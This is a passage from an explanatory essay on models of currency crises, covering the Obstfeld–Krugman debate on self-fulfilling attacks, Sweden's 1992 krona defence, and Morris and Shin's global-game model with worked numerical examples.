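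The effects of doubts can also build up over time. In a comment published with Krugman's paper, Obstfeld points out that high interest rates this year add to the government's debt next year, so it has more to gain from a devaluation that reduces the debt's real value. Jobs lost this year may also not return next year. An economist who looks at the country just before the collapse may blame the crisis on heavy debt and high unemployment, although earlier doubts about the peg caused part of both.

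### Mexico's unsold bonds

Expectations can trap a government in the same way when it borrows. Timothy Kehoe, who also commented on Krugman's paper, gives the example of Mexico in the winter of 1994–95. After the murder of a presidential candidate in March 1994, the government replaced much of its peso debt with *tesobonos*, short-term bonds whose value followed the dollar. These carried lower interest rates, but the government had to keep selling new ones to repay the old.

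Mexico devalued in December. At the next three auctions, on 27 December, 3 January and 10 January, investors bought $143 million of the $1.5 billion in bonds on offer. They feared a default, and by refusing to lend they made one seem unavoidable.

Kehoe and Harold Cole had built a model of this situation. It has a crisis zone in which the government would repay its debts if it could borrow again but would default if it could not. In that zone, a lender who expects the others to refuse to lend should refuse too. Long-term debt greatly reduces the danger because the government then needs to borrow little in any one month.

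Kehoe explains only the failed auctions this way. He attributes the devaluation to a series of political shocks and a government that treated each of them as temporary. Peter Garber, in a third comment, rejects the self-fulfilling account of Mexico altogether, because the first to sell pesos were large Mexican banks and other insiders, who were well placed to know about real problems. Their selling is good evidence about the run on the peso, but it is less relevant to the auctions, where investors were deciding whether to lend to a government that depended on their lending.

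### Sunspots

If a peg in the crisis zone can either last or collapse, something has to tip traders towards one outcome. Economists use the term "sunspot" for an event that does this by coordinating expectations, without affecting the fundamentals.

In the two-trader game with reserves of 10, a coin toss can determine whether the traders attack the currency. Suppose both watch the same toss, and each believes that the other will sell on heads and hold on tails. A trader who held on heads would miss a profit of 1.5, and one who sold on tails would lose 1. Both therefore follow the coin, even though it has nothing to do with the currency.

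In Obstfeld's 1984 model, a lottery in each period has a fixed probability of setting off a run, provided that domestic credit is high enough for a run to be profitable. Investors know this, so domestic interest rates rise above foreign ones while the peg still holds.

Obstfeld finds that the model works with any crisis probability from zero up to a limit, which he needs so that fear of a run does not exhaust the reserves on its own. The fundamentals determine whether a crisis is possible, but the model gives no way to work out how likely it is, which is a serious weakness if the aim is prediction. Danielsson's *Currency Crisis Models* (2013), which teaches much the same loss function, lists among the standing criticisms the lack of a convincing theory of how markets shift from one outcome to the other.

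Unlike a coin toss, the events that trigger actual crises usually carry some information. Kehoe accepts that a political shock can serve the same role as the coin toss, as long as the crisis might not have followed. Schlesinger's interview in September 1992 contained real news about the Bundesbank's opinions, but it also gave every trader the same reason to expect the others to sell.

A famous speculator might deliberately trigger an attack. Krugman suggests that there is no better sunspot than the news that George Soros is selling a currency. Other traders only have to believe that enough people will follow Soros, even if they don't think he knows anything they don't. Obstfeld is sceptical, because such a speculator could start a scare about a sound currency such as the Austrian schilling, quietly buy Austrian debt while it was cheap, and then announce that the defences had held. Traders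 who understood this would be slower to follow him.

### Illiquid but solvent

Some economists concluded from these models that no fixed exchange rate was safe if money could move freely across borders. Krugman says he wrote his paper after hearing people claim that speculators could attack any peg, however responsible the government's policies. Obstfeld replied that this claim was a "straw man". In his models, expectations can change the outcome only within a crisis zone. Outside it, a government that has good fundamentals or would lose enough by abandoning its peg will keep it despite rumours, and one with bad enough fundamentals will devalue even without them.

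He also objects to sorting crises into those that fundamentals justified and those that came from nowhere, because he thinks every attack depends on some real weakness. He asks instead whether the weakness made a collapse inevitable, and compares this to asking whether a bank is insolvent or only illiquid.

A bank is insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth, and illiquid if it has enough assets but can't turn them into cash in time. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has 30 in cash. It has also made loans that will bring in 84 if it waits but only 35 if it sells them today. If only the depositors who need their money now withdraw, they take 20, and the bank will later have 94 with which to repay the other 80, so it is solvent. But if everyone withdraws today, the bank can raise only 65, and those at the back of the queue get nothing. Each depositor who expects a run should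 therefore join it.

Angeletos finds three ranges of cash in a model of this type, much like the three levels of reserves in the currency game. With these loans, a bank with 70 in cash could pay everyone at once, so nobody would have a reason to panic. A bank with 15 would have to sell loans cheaply even to meet ordinary withdrawals, and patient depositors would lose money by waiting. In a wide range between those amounts, the bank can survive or fail.

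Obstfeld had noted in 1984 that currency runs differ from bank runs. A bank run does damage by itself, because the bank has to sell good loans at a loss. In his model, a currency run breaks a viable peg only if people expect the government to change its policy in response. Governments stop bank runs by insuring deposits, and if everyone believes the guarantee, it may never have to pay out. In Obstfeld's model, by contrast, the mere expectation of a government response destroys a system that would otherwise have worked.

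His best example of a solvent currency is the French franc. Traders attacked it heavily in the summer of 1993, and on 2 August the ERM's members widened their bands from 2.25% to 15% either side of the central rates. France could now let the franc fall a long way without leaving the system. The franc, like the Belgian and Danish currencies, dropped below its old floor for a time, but all three averaged close to their earlier rates against the mark in 1995. If traders had attacked because France was bound to want a much cheaper franc, France would probably have made more use of the wider band.

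Conditions may have improved after 1993. Obstfeld replies that improvement was always possible, and that a country in temporary trouble needs time for it to happen. Still, the franc shows only that one peg under attack was probably not bound to fail. Danielsson notes that attacks mostly come after fundamentals have worsened, which fits Obstfeld's crisis zone but also fits the view that bad fundamentals alone cause pegs to collapse.

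Garber thinks the data can never distinguish self-fulfilling attacks from attacks by traders who foresee a change in policy. If a government loosens its policy after an attack, the attack may have forced it to, or traders may have attacked because they foresaw the loosening. Interest rates and reserves could look the same in both cases. Obstfeld largely agrees that nobody can isolate the self-fulfilling part of a crisis with certainty, so his argument shows more convincingly that such crises can happen than that they have happened.

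Critics also dispute the logic. Some doubt that both outcomes remain possible once each trader sees the fundamentals slightly differently. Krugman argues that if everyone knows a peg must eventually fall, traders will attack it as soon as they can succeed. Kehoe tested Krugman's argument by assuming that the government suffers both from what people expected it to do today and from what they expect it to do tomorrow. With equal weights on the two expectations and an exit cost of 100, if everyone knows that the currency will float tomorrow, a peg overvalued by 7% collapses today, while one overvalued by 4% may either survive or collapse.

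## The case that attacks come as soon as they can succeed

In Obstfeld's account, a weak peg can last for years if traders happen to trust it. Krugman thinks this is true only while conditions are not getting worse. If traders know that a peg must eventually fall, he argues, they will attack on the first day that an attack can succeed, because waiting for a rumour or chance event to coordinate them would mean passing up a sure profit.

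He had reached the same conclusion in 1979 about a government that makes no choices, and the argument is easiest to follow in that case.

### A government that prints money

The idea came from a 1978 study of the gold market, in which the economists Salant and Henderson showed that if a government holds the price of gold steady by selling from a stockpile, speculators will eventually buy everything left in a sudden rush. Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) applied this to currencies. In its "standard" crisis, a government's reserves decline gradually until a speculative attack takes the rest all at once, usually well before they would have run out without an attack.

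Models of this kind are now called first-generation models. Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified Krugman's model in 1984, and *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) explains the simpler version. In it, the government spends more than it collects in taxes, and the central bank prints money to cover the gap. People already hold as much money as they want, so they exchange the new money for foreign currency at the central bank. The bank loses one unit of reserves for every unit it prints.

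The amount of money people want to hold follows the same rule as in Obstfeld's 1984 model:

M = αS − β × (expected rise in S)

While people trust the peg, they do not expect S, the price of foreign currency, to rise. After the peg falls, the printing goes on and S rises by μ/α a month, where μ is the amount printed each month. People then want to hold less money than before, by βμ/α. The attack comes when reserves have fallen to exactly that amount:

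Critical reserves = βμ/α

At this level, traders can exchange all the money they no longer want for all the remaining reserves, so the price of foreign currency doesn't jump.

The country in Obstfeld's example has 100 units of money, 20 of reserves and 80 of domestic credit, with a price of 1, α of 100 and β of 600. If it prints 1 unit a month, its reserves would last 20 months without an attack. But the critical level is 600 × 1 / 100, or 6, and reserves reach it after 14 months. The table shows what would happen if the peg ended at different times.

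| Month the peg ends | Reserves left | Price of foreign currency afterwards | Result for buyers who paid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.96 | Lose 4% |
| 14 | 6 | 1.00 | Break even |
| 17 | 3 | 1.03 | Gain 3% |
| 20 | 0 | 1.06 | Gain 6%, if they bought just before |

Nobody wants to attack in month 10, because the buyers would lose money. Suppose everyone plans to attack in month 17. They would make 3% overnight, but they would have only 3 units of reserves to share. A trader who went a day early could take all of them. Every other trader can see this, so they all plan to go a day early, and then a day before that. The date keeps moving earlier until month 14, when there is no longer any gain from being first.

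If the government prints 2 units a month, the critical level doubles to 12 and the attack comes in month 4, when the central bank still has more than half of its original reserves. Feenstra and Taylor explain in their textbook that, in general, faster credit growth brings an earlier collapse and a larger loss of reserves on the day of the attack. They add that this kind of model has worked well for many past crises, including several in Latin America in the 1980s.

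This country's central bank would lose all its reserves in a day, with no bad news to explain it. The collapse would look like a panic, even though anyone could have worked out the date more than a year earlier.

Krugman points out that the printing-press model also has a crisis zone. On any one day when reserves are between 0 and 6, the peg would survive if people expected it to last and collapse if they expected it to fall. Someone who looked only at that day couldn't tell which would happen, but traders who know where reserves are heading can rule out survival by backward induction, which means reasoning from a known end back to the present. On this view, countries do have crisis zones, but they are attacked as soon as they enter them and so don't spend long there.

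Krugman's test for calling a crisis self-fulfilling is therefore strict. The peg would have to have survived that month without an attack, and the same attack would have to have worked several months earlier. The first condition is not enough because the country in the table also meets it. The second would mean that the country had already been in the crisis zone for months without anyone attacking.

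### A government with a choice

Obstfeld objected that the governments whose currencies were attacked in 1992 were not printing money to pay their bills. Krugman agrees, and accepts that it is more accurate to describe a government as weighing the drawbacks of keeping its peg against those of abandoning it. He then adds steadily worsening conditions, the one feature the newer models left out.

He lists several ways this can happen. If a country's inflation is higher than its trading partners', its currency becomes more overvalued each year. Unemployment can do more harm the longer it lasts, even if the rate stays the same, because families use up their savings and the long-term unemployed become harder to employ. Foreign or domestic debt can build up. A government can also run out of time as an election approaches or its majority in parliament shrinks.

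In the running example, with a and b both 1 and an exit cost of 100, the government leaves once the overvaluation and the expected devaluation add up to more than 10%. Suppose the overvaluation grows by half a percentage point a month. When it reaches 10.5%, the government leaves even if everyone trusts the peg. A month earlier the overvaluation is 10%, but traders already know that a 10.5% devaluation is coming. The two add up to 20.5%, so the government leaves that month instead. Traders can foresee this too, so the same reasoning applies to the month before.

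When the overvaluation is 5%, traders who expect a devaluation of 5.5% next month bring the total to 10.5%, and the government abandons the peg. At 4.5%, the total would be only 9.5%, so the government would keep the peg even if traders were certain that it would abandon it next month. The peg therefore falls when the overvaluation reaches 5%, the lower edge of the crisis zone. If people had continued to trust the peg, the government would have kept it for another eleven months.

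Few countries are certain to get worse, so Krugman also works out what happens if conditions may improve. Let p be the chance that the next change is for the worse. Near the top of the crisis zone, traders know that one more piece of bad luck would finish the peg. However optimistic they are otherwise, they must expect at least a devaluation of d with probability p, or pd on average. That expectation may be enough to break the peg straight away, which makes the next level down dangerous too. Working down in this way, he finds that the peg must fall once

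(a + pb)d > √C

With the same numbers as before, the condition gives these limits:

| Chance that conditions worsen | Peg must fall above | Peg may survive or fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | From 5% to 10% |
| 0.25 | 8% | From 5% to 8% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | From 5% to 6.7% |
| 1 | 5% | Never |

(Krugman also prints a simpler formula, which would put the limit at 7.5% when p is 0.5, but it doesn't follow from this condition.)

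Obstfeld's original result is the top row, where nobody worries about the future. In the second row, conditions are three times as likely to improve as to worsen, but the zone still loses two-fifths of its width. It disappears only in the bottom row, where decline is certain. Krugman says that uncertainty about the future brings back the possibility of self-fulfilling crises, and Obstfeld replied that this "basically ceded the ground".

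### Testing a government's resolve

Traders also have to guess how much a government would lose by abandoning its peg. Krugman admits that he misjudged several governments in the 1990s. Some gave up sooner than he expected. Norman Lamont promised to defend the pound, then said that its devaluation had him singing in the bath. Others held on longer, such as Argentina's, which kept the peso at one dollar through a banking crisis and unemployment above 20%. Nobody, perhaps not even the government itself, can be sure how far it will go to defend a peg until traders attack.

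Suppose the government's exit cost is either 100 or 400. Traders don't know which and think the two equally likely, but they do know that conditions are getting worse. A government with the lower cost abandons the peg when the overvaluation and the expected devaluation add up to more than 10%. One with the higher cost abandons it when they add up to more than 20%.

The first attack comes when the currency is overvalued by 6.7%. Traders see an even chance of a 6.7% devaluation, so on average they expect 3.3%. The overvaluation and the expected devaluation add up to 10%, and a government with the lower cost of abandoning the peg gives up. A government with the higher cost defends the peg, which shows traders that its cost is the higher one, and they stop selling. The peg is then safe until the overvaluation reaches 10%. At that point traders expect a 10% devaluation, the total reaches 20%,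 and this government abandons the peg too.

Krugman calls the first of these a "probing" attack. It can't come before 6.7%. At 6%, for example, traders see only an even chance that the government would give in, so they expect a devaluation of 3% on average. Adding that to the 6% gives 9%, and even a government with the lower cost wouldn't devalue at that level.

If traders knew that the exit cost was 400, the government would face only one attack, at 10%. Because they aren't sure, it also has to fight off an attack at 6.7%, which temporarily raises its loss from 44 to 100. The same uncertainty helps a government whose exit cost is only 100, because traders who knew that cost would have attacked at 5%. Traders therefore test a peg when they know that the government can abandon it but don't know how much that would cost.

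Tests don't always happen. If the higher cost were 150 instead of 400, a single attack at 6.1% overvaluation would break the peg at either cost, before overvaluation reached the 6.7% at which a test would begin. A test can happen without any trader looking for information. Each one sells because selling is profitable at those odds, and everyone learns about the government from how it responds.

Garber uses a similar idea to fit the European crises of 1992 and 1993 into a first-generation model. In his view, what mattered was how much the Bundesbank would lend to central banks with weak currencies. The ERM's rules set no limit, but traders guessed there was one. In the printing example, a central bank that could borrow 10 units after its own reserves ran out would delay the attack by ten months. If traders cut their estimate of what it could borrow from 10 to 5, the attack would come five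 months sooner. Traders learned more about the Bundesbank's limit from each currency that fell in 1992, and by the summer of 1993 they had reason to attack the franc. The Bundesbank supported the franc unreservedly, which Garber thinks traders could not have known in advance.

He tells a similar story about the months after Mexico's devaluation. Traders who had lost money there realised how little they knew, and sold the currencies of other countries that depended on foreign capital as Mexico did. Most of those countries' governments showed that they would accept a brief credit shortage to protect their currencies, and traders stopped selling them.

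Failed attacks like these are hard to explain with the simplest first-generation model, in which every attack empties the reserves. One example is Flood and Kramer's own case, Greece in 1994. Greece was letting the drachma fall only slowly to control inflation, while its public debt had reached about 120% of national income. In May it removed its last controls on short-term movements of money, and rumours spread that a devaluation would follow. The Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion in a week, a quarter of its liquid reserves, and raised its overnight penalty rate to 185%. By mid-June the drachma had more than recovered its losses against the dollar.

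Flood and Kramer suggest that the attack came when it did because selling the drachma had suddenly become easy, and that it failed because the Bank of Greece made selling expensive again. A probing attack would look much the same, except that traders would also have learned something about the government from the high interest rates.

### Sweden's two attacks

Krugman's main example of a probing attack is Sweden. Sweden was outside the Exchange Rate Mechanism and had pegged the krona to the ECU on its own in May 1991, so no other central bank had to help defend the peg. It also had a poor record, having devalued in 1976, 1977, 1981 and 1982, according to Monetary Frameworks, which classifies countries' monetary policies. By 1992 the government regretted those devaluations and refused to devalue again, according to the Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2022).

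Svensson traces Sweden's economic troubles to a spending boom in the late 1980s, when households spent up to 6% more than their income. Inflation later reached 10%, and Swedish goods became expensive relative to foreign goods. Then households began saving 8% of their income, demand collapsed, and inflation fell to about 2%. Property companies went bankrupt, and the banks that had lent to them were soon in trouble too. Because people doubted the peg, interest rates stayed high while inflation fell, and the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) rose from under 0.5% to 10% in less than two years.

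The attack began on 8 September 1992, when Finland floated its currency and traders turned to Sweden's. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, raised its marginal rate, the rate it charged banks for overnight loans, from 16% to 24%. The Independent reported that it promised to use "all means at its disposal". The next day it raised the rate to 75%. "The sky is the limit," a government spokesman told Marshall (1992), in *Key Swedish interest rate raised to 75%*. The Riksbank cut the rate to 20% the following Monday, but traders began talking of devaluation again almost at once. The yield on three-month Swedish treasury bills jumped by more than 8 percentage points to 27.5%, according to The Independent.

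On 16 September, the day Britain left the ERM, the Riksbank raised the marginal rate to 500%. A trader who borrowed kronor at that rate for a week would pay about 9.6% of the loan in interest, nearly all the profit from a 10% devaluation. At the 15% rate Britain had planned, a week's interest would have been about 0.3%. Bengt Dennis, the Riksbank's governor, reportedly said later that his limit had been 4,000%, or about 11% a day. At that rate, even a trader certain of a 10% devaluation the next day would have lost money.

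The defence held, and three days later the government and the Social Democratic opposition agreed on a package to reduce the budget deficit. The Riksbank cut the rate to 50%, then to 24% after a second package, and to 11.5% later in the autumn. But according to the bank's own account, *1992*, unease about the krona continued and money kept leaving the country. When another attack came in November, the bank did not go back to 500%, and on 19 November it let the krona float.

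Krugman uses this sequence to warn against hindsight. Traders had attacked in September and failed, but anyone who saw only the November collapse might have concluded that an attack a month or two earlier would surely have worked. Obstfeld and Rogoff had claimed that the September attack on the pound would also have succeeded in August, and Krugman asks how they could know.

Sweden fits his model fairly well. The government showed during one attack that it would bear a very high cost, the attackers withdrew, and a later attack succeeded. It is less clear that conditions worsened enough in two months to explain the different result. But by then the pound and the lira had floated and Spain had devalued, and Svensson notes that a peg becomes more costly to keep when rival currencies fall. Swedish exporters now faced cheaper British and Italian goods, so the krona was more overvalued than before,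 and this did not require any change within Sweden.

The Riksbank's account also differs from the model, in which a successful defence ends all suspicion until conditions have worsened further. In Sweden the suspicion faded enough for interest rates to come down but never went away. In *Efter syndafloden*, an article written four days after the float, Sandberg points to Sweden's net foreign debt of nearly 700 billion kronor. With that much debt, the slightest rumour of trouble could set off a flight from Swedish securities too large for the Riksbank to stop.

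### When a tough defence makes a peg less believable

*Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Drazen and Masson, 1994) offers an explanation for how a government could defend its currency with a 500% interest rate in September and be less trusted in November. It argues that even a tough policymaker will abandon a promise if things get bad enough. Economists had usually treated credibility as a matter of the policymaker's character, so that each tough decision made the next promise more believable. In Drazen and Masson's model, the government keeps the peg in good times but devalues if unemployment rises too high, and a tough government differs from a soft one only in how much unemployment it will accept.

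In an example with invented numbers, a soft government devalues if unemployment goes above 9%, and a tough one only if it goes above 12%. People think the government is equally likely to be soft or tough. They expect unemployment this year to be 7%, 8%, 9% or 10%, with equal chances. A soft government would devalue only at 10%, which has a one in four chance, and a tough one would not devalue at any of these rates, so people put the chance of a devaluation at 12.5%.

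Unemployment turns out to be 10%, and the government keeps the peg, so everyone now knows that it is tough. If unemployment next year were again somewhere from 7% to 10%, the chance of a devaluation would be zero. But people who lost their jobs while interest rates were high may not find new ones quickly. Suppose that unemployment next year is therefore equally likely to be 10%, 11%, 12% or 13%. Even a tough government would devalue at 13%, so the chance of a devaluation is now 25%. That is twice as likely as before, although the government's reputation is as good as it could be.

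Drazen and Masson argue that a tough policy may lower credibility, but only if bad conditions last from one year to the next. They also found support for this idea in interest rates from the European Monetary System, the wider arrangement that included the ERM.

In Krugman's model of probing attacks, defending the peg hurts the government while the attack lasts but doesn't change the fundamentals. A government that withstands the attack is then safe for a while. But if the defence adds to unemployment or debt, it also brings the next attack closer. Sweden's 500% interest rate lasted only a few days and probably did less lasting damage than the two years of rising real interest rates before it. Those rising rates were also part of the burden of keeping a peg that people doubted.

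### Traders large enough to start a crisis

If a peg can last or collapse depending on what people expect, a trader who could change those expectations could easily get rich by betting against the currency and then setting off an attack. Krugman calls such traders "Soroi", after George Soros, and thinks they make a peg less likely to survive for long in the crisis zone.

A large trader could raise the cost of the peg directly by selling the country's currency and bonds, because investors would want a higher interest rate to hold the extra supply. Krugman doubts that this matters much. The sale would in effect be a sterilised intervention against the currency, and studies suggest that one large enough to move interest rates would be beyond even Soros's means. A government can also intervene on a far larger scale to support the currency.

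He thinks that a trader's reputation is more powerful, because news that Soros is selling could be the sunspot that sets off an attack. In the example with an even chance of worsening, the peg may survive or fall at any overvaluation between 5% and 6.7%. A trader with this power has no reason to wait for 6.7% and would attack at 5%. The trader might not even need to act, because once the overvaluation reached 5%, everyone else would expect the attack and sell first.

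Krugman calls his analysis very incomplete and points out one of its problems. If everyone knows that Soros can start a crisis, it is hard to see who would take the other side of his bet at the old price. A similar puzzle comes up in company takeovers, where shareholders who expect a bidder to make their shares more valuable refuse to sell them cheaply.

Obstfeld adds that Soros also loses money, and that others would provoke crises too if it were so profitable. He also expects traders to grow wary of false alarms, and cites a model by Bénabou and Laroque in which a market guru who keeps deceiving people eventually loses all influence, although a new guru can then take over.

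Even if Krugman is right about large traders, this part of his argument supports much of Obstfeld's case. A peg overvalued by 5% might never have become more overvalued. If a large trader breaks it, traders can predict when it will collapse, but it could have lasted if they had left it alone. Krugman accepts part of this. Economists have always laughed at government officials for blaming currency crises on sinister foreigners, but he says the officials have a point if crises can be self-fulfilling. In that case, he says, it might make sense to discourage or even prosecute people who start crises on purpose.

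### Replies to the backward induction

Kehoe objects that Krugman's result depends on which expectations hurt the government. In Krugman's version, the government suffers this month because people expect a devaluation next month. In Obstfeld's, it suffers because people expected a devaluation this month when they made earlier decisions, such as agreeing on wages. If only those earlier expectations matter, expecting a devaluation next month has no effect this month. A peg overvalued by 10% this month and 10.5% next month will certainly fall next month, but it can still survive this month if people set wages expecting it to survive.

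Krugman concedes in a footnote that backward induction doesn't work in Obstfeld's formal model, because nobody in it has a reason to look more than one period ahead. Neither his version nor Obstfeld's is obviously right. Krugman's is a better fit for floating-rate mortgages like Britain's, because interest rates rise as soon as people expect a devaluation in the near future, while Obstfeld's fits wage bargains. Kehoe thinks that choosing between them would take a fuller model in which people and governments plan ahead, and his own combination of the two leaves part of the crisis zone in place. Krugman doubts that such details would change the general result.

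Obstfeld's main objection is that more than one future may be possible, depending on what people expect. Krugman assumes that the overvaluation follows the same path whatever people think, but unions that expect a devaluation demand higher wages, which make the currency more overvalued. In the running example, the overvaluation might grow by a full point a month if people distrust the peg and not at all if they trust it. Traders then can't work backwards from a known collapse, because whether the peg collapses depends on what they believe now. Obstfeld also objects that Krugman never explains what follows a devaluation, although Krugman's earlier work had shown that this affects when an attack comes.

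If conditions are getting worse and traders can see it, interest rates should rise well before a crisis, as the risk of a devaluation grows. In most of the countries attacked in 1992, rates hardly moved until August. Krugman suspects that traders were short-sighted, and admits that this is awkward for both sides of the debate. Obstfeld thinks it is worse for Krugman, because traders who can't see an obvious decline are unlikely to reason backward through a long chain of steps. Sweden is an exception, as Svensson finds that investors had expected a devaluation of the krona for some time before the crisis, and he considers its collapse no surprise.

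Norway fits Krugman's account less well. Its banks were weak and its unemployment had risen sharply, but Obstfeld says its currency was hardly overvalued, it exported more than it imported, and its government had more assets than debts. Forecasters expected a recovery. Norway survived the attacks of early autumn but let its currency float in December. Belgium, with a public debt as large as Italy's, did not face a serious attack until the following year.

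Krugman's paper ends by advising economists to presume, for the time being, that countries in a currency crisis have mostly brought it on themselves. Obstfeld objects that this has implausibly strong implications. If conditions were steadily worsening in every country that had a crisis, then no country ever has merely temporary trouble, and no peg ever falls to an attack it could have outlasted. At the end of the discussion, Krugman suggested that both sides had set up their theories so that weak evidence would count in their favour. When a crisis follows a modest decline in conditions, one side can say that the decline explains the crisis, while the other can say that the decline was too small to explain it.

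Krugman changed his mind within a few years, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, and conceded that crises can be self-fulfilling. "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right," he wrote in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999). His backward induction still applies to a peg that everyone knows is doomed, if doubts about tomorrow are enough to hurt the government today.

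## The case that shared information decides whether an attack forms

Obstfeld's and Krugman's models both assume that every trader knows how weak the peg is, knows that every other trader knows it, and so on. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) instead let each trader see the fundamentals with a small private error. A peg in the crisis zone then has only one possible outcome, which the fundamentals determine. Economists call this kind of model a global game.

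Morris and Shin wanted to explain the timing of attacks. They write that, by most accounts, the ERM had been ripe for attack for at least two years before its crisis, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. If concerted selling would have worked on any day in those periods, a model with two possible outcomes can't explain why the selling started when it did, unless economists add an outside trigger, called a sunspot.

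### A simple version of the model

In Morris and Shin's model, the profit from an attack depends on the fundamentals. Later work often uses a simpler version, set out in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007). A very large number of traders each choose whether to attack the peg or hold. The government gives up if the share of traders who attack is at least θ, so θ measures the strength of the peg. An attack costs c whether or not it succeeds, and success pays 1. A trader should therefore attack if the chance of success is greater than c.

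If θ is zero or less, the government gives up even if nobody attacks. If θ is above 1, the peg survives even if everybody attacks. The crisis zone lies in between. If all the traders can see that θ is 0.5, for example, they can either all attack and win or all hold, as in Obstfeld's game with two traders.

The cost c is expressed as a fraction of the possible gain. It is about 0.014 for a trader who borrows pounds for five days at 10% a year and hopes for a 10% devaluation. It is about 0.96 for a trader who borrows for a week at Sweden's 500% and hopes for the same devaluation.

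### Knowing what other traders know

Suppose that each trader's reading of θ is wrong by at most 0.01, and that one trader reads 0.50. This trader is sure that θ is at least 0.49, so the peg won't fall by itself. But another trader might have read 0.48 and think that θ could be 0.47. That trader might worry about someone who has read 0.46 and thinks that θ could be 0.45. The lowest possible θ drops by 0.02 with each trader in this chain, and for the 26th trader it is below zero.

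A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When each person's information contains a private error, however small, it is never common knowledge that the peg can stand without an attack. Even when everyone knows that it can, and everyone knows that everyone knows, some later step in the sequence fails.

No real trader follows such a chain for 26 steps, but it matters in the model because a trader's best choice depends on what others will do, which depends on what they think others will do. Morris and Shin say that a "grain of doubt" about other people's beliefs can cause a crisis even if everyone knows the peg is not doomed.

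### Ruling out choices from both ends

A dominated strategy does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Morris and Shin's result follows from repeatedly removing such strategies, and *Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) sets out the steps. In the example below, c is 0.2 and readings can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely.

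A trader who reads 0.03 thinks that θ lies between −0.02 and 0.08. There is a 20% chance that θ is below zero, in which case the peg will fall even if nobody attacks. That chance is just high enough for the expected gain from attacking to cover the cost. Anyone with a lower reading should attack regardless of what the others do.

The other traders can work this out. If everyone with a reading below 0.03 attacks, they break any peg with θ up to about 0.07, including some that would have survived without an attack. That makes attacking worthwhile for anyone with a reading below about 0.10. With these extra attackers, the group can break slightly stronger pegs, so traders with slightly higher readings should attack too.

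The same reasoning also works starting from the highest readings. A trader with a reading above 1.03 thinks there is less than a 20% chance that even an attack by everyone would succeed, and so holds. Without these traders, an attack on a peg with θ just below 1 fails, so traders with slightly lower readings should hold too.

| Round of reasoning | Traders attack if they read less than | Traders hold if they read more than |
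|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two limits meet at 0.83. When θ is 0.80, exactly 80% of traders read less than 0.83 and attack, which is just enough to break the peg. The peg therefore falls only if θ is 0.80 or less. When θ is 0.82, 60% of traders attack, but the peg survives and they lose their money.

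Heinemann and Illing show that sunspots can't restore the second outcome. A trader who reads 0.02 attacks regardless of the sunspot, so sunspots don't change the first round of reasoning or any later one.

If every trader could see θ exactly, this reasoning would stop after the first round. Traders would attack if θ was below 0 and hold if it was above 1, but a trader who saw θ just inside the crisis zone would have no reason to fear that it was just outside.

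### The trader at the cutoff

A quicker way to find the threshold is to consider the trader whose reading is exactly at the cutoff between attacking and holding. Traders with lower readings attack, so this trader needs to know how many of them there are. But the trader can't tell from a single reading whether it is high or low compared with everyone else's. As far as this trader can tell, the share of traders with lower readings is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

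An attack succeeds if that share is at least θ\*, the strength of the strongest peg that falls. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of success is 1 − θ\*. The trader at the cutoff is undecided, so this chance must equal the cost:

1 − θ\* = c, or θ\* = 1 − c

Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, derive the same result from two equations. Let x\* be the cutoff reading, σ the typical size of the errors, and F the function that gives the chance of an error below any given size. Then

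F((x\* − θ\*) / σ) = θ\*

F((θ\* − x\*) / σ) = c

In the first equation, the share of traders who attack is just enough to break the peg. In the second, a trader at the cutoff expects to break even. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the two left-hand sides add up to 1, so θ\* + c = 1. The size of the errors doesn't affect this result, provided it isn't zero.

When c is 0.2 and traders' readings of θ can be wrong by up to 0.05, 85% of traders attack a peg with a θ of 0.795. The peg falls because it could survive an attack by only 79% of them. The government would have kept it if nobody had attacked.

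The model therefore supports Obstfeld's view that attacks can destroy commitments that would otherwise have lasted. Every peg with a θ between 0 and 0.8 falls only because traders expect other traders to attack. But Krugman is right that traders don't wait for a chance event to coordinate them, since each trader can infer from the fundamentals roughly what the others will do.

Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, argue that crises can follow bad fundamentals even when expectations cause them. In a global game, traders are most pessimistic about what other traders will do when fundamentals are weak, so that is when crises occur. Economists testing these theories had often counted this pattern as evidence against self-fulfilling crises.

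### What moves the threshold

The formula implies that a peg has little protection when betting against it is cheap. For the trader who borrows pounds at 10% for five days, c is 0.014 and the threshold is 0.986, so a peg falls unless it could survive an attack by almost every trader. At Sweden's 500% interest rate, the threshold drops to about 0.04. But this calculation treats the strength of the peg as fixed, and rates that high also harm the economy, which makes a government more willing to abandon the peg.

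A small tax on currency trades also raises c, but the amount depends on the devaluation traders expect. A tax of 0.1% adds 0.05 to c if they expect a 2% devaluation, but only 0.01 if they expect 10%. Morris and Shin reached a similar conclusion in 1998. Such taxes affect attacks most when a successful attack would do the least damage.

They also argued that the amount of money speculators control hardly matters if everyone is well informed. Heinemann and Illing report that this argument depended on a faulty formula, which Heinemann later corrected. In the simple version, if traders have twice as much money, half as many can break the same peg, and the threshold doubles.

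### Why public news is different

A published estimate of θ gives each trader information about the peg and about what all the other traders have seen. If the estimate is precise enough, it makes more than one outcome possible again.

Economists measure the precision of news as 1 divided by the variance of its errors (the square of their standard deviation). Let α be the precision of the public news and β the precision of each trader's private reading. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, give the condition that guarantees a single threshold when errors follow a normal distribution:

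α < √(2πβ)

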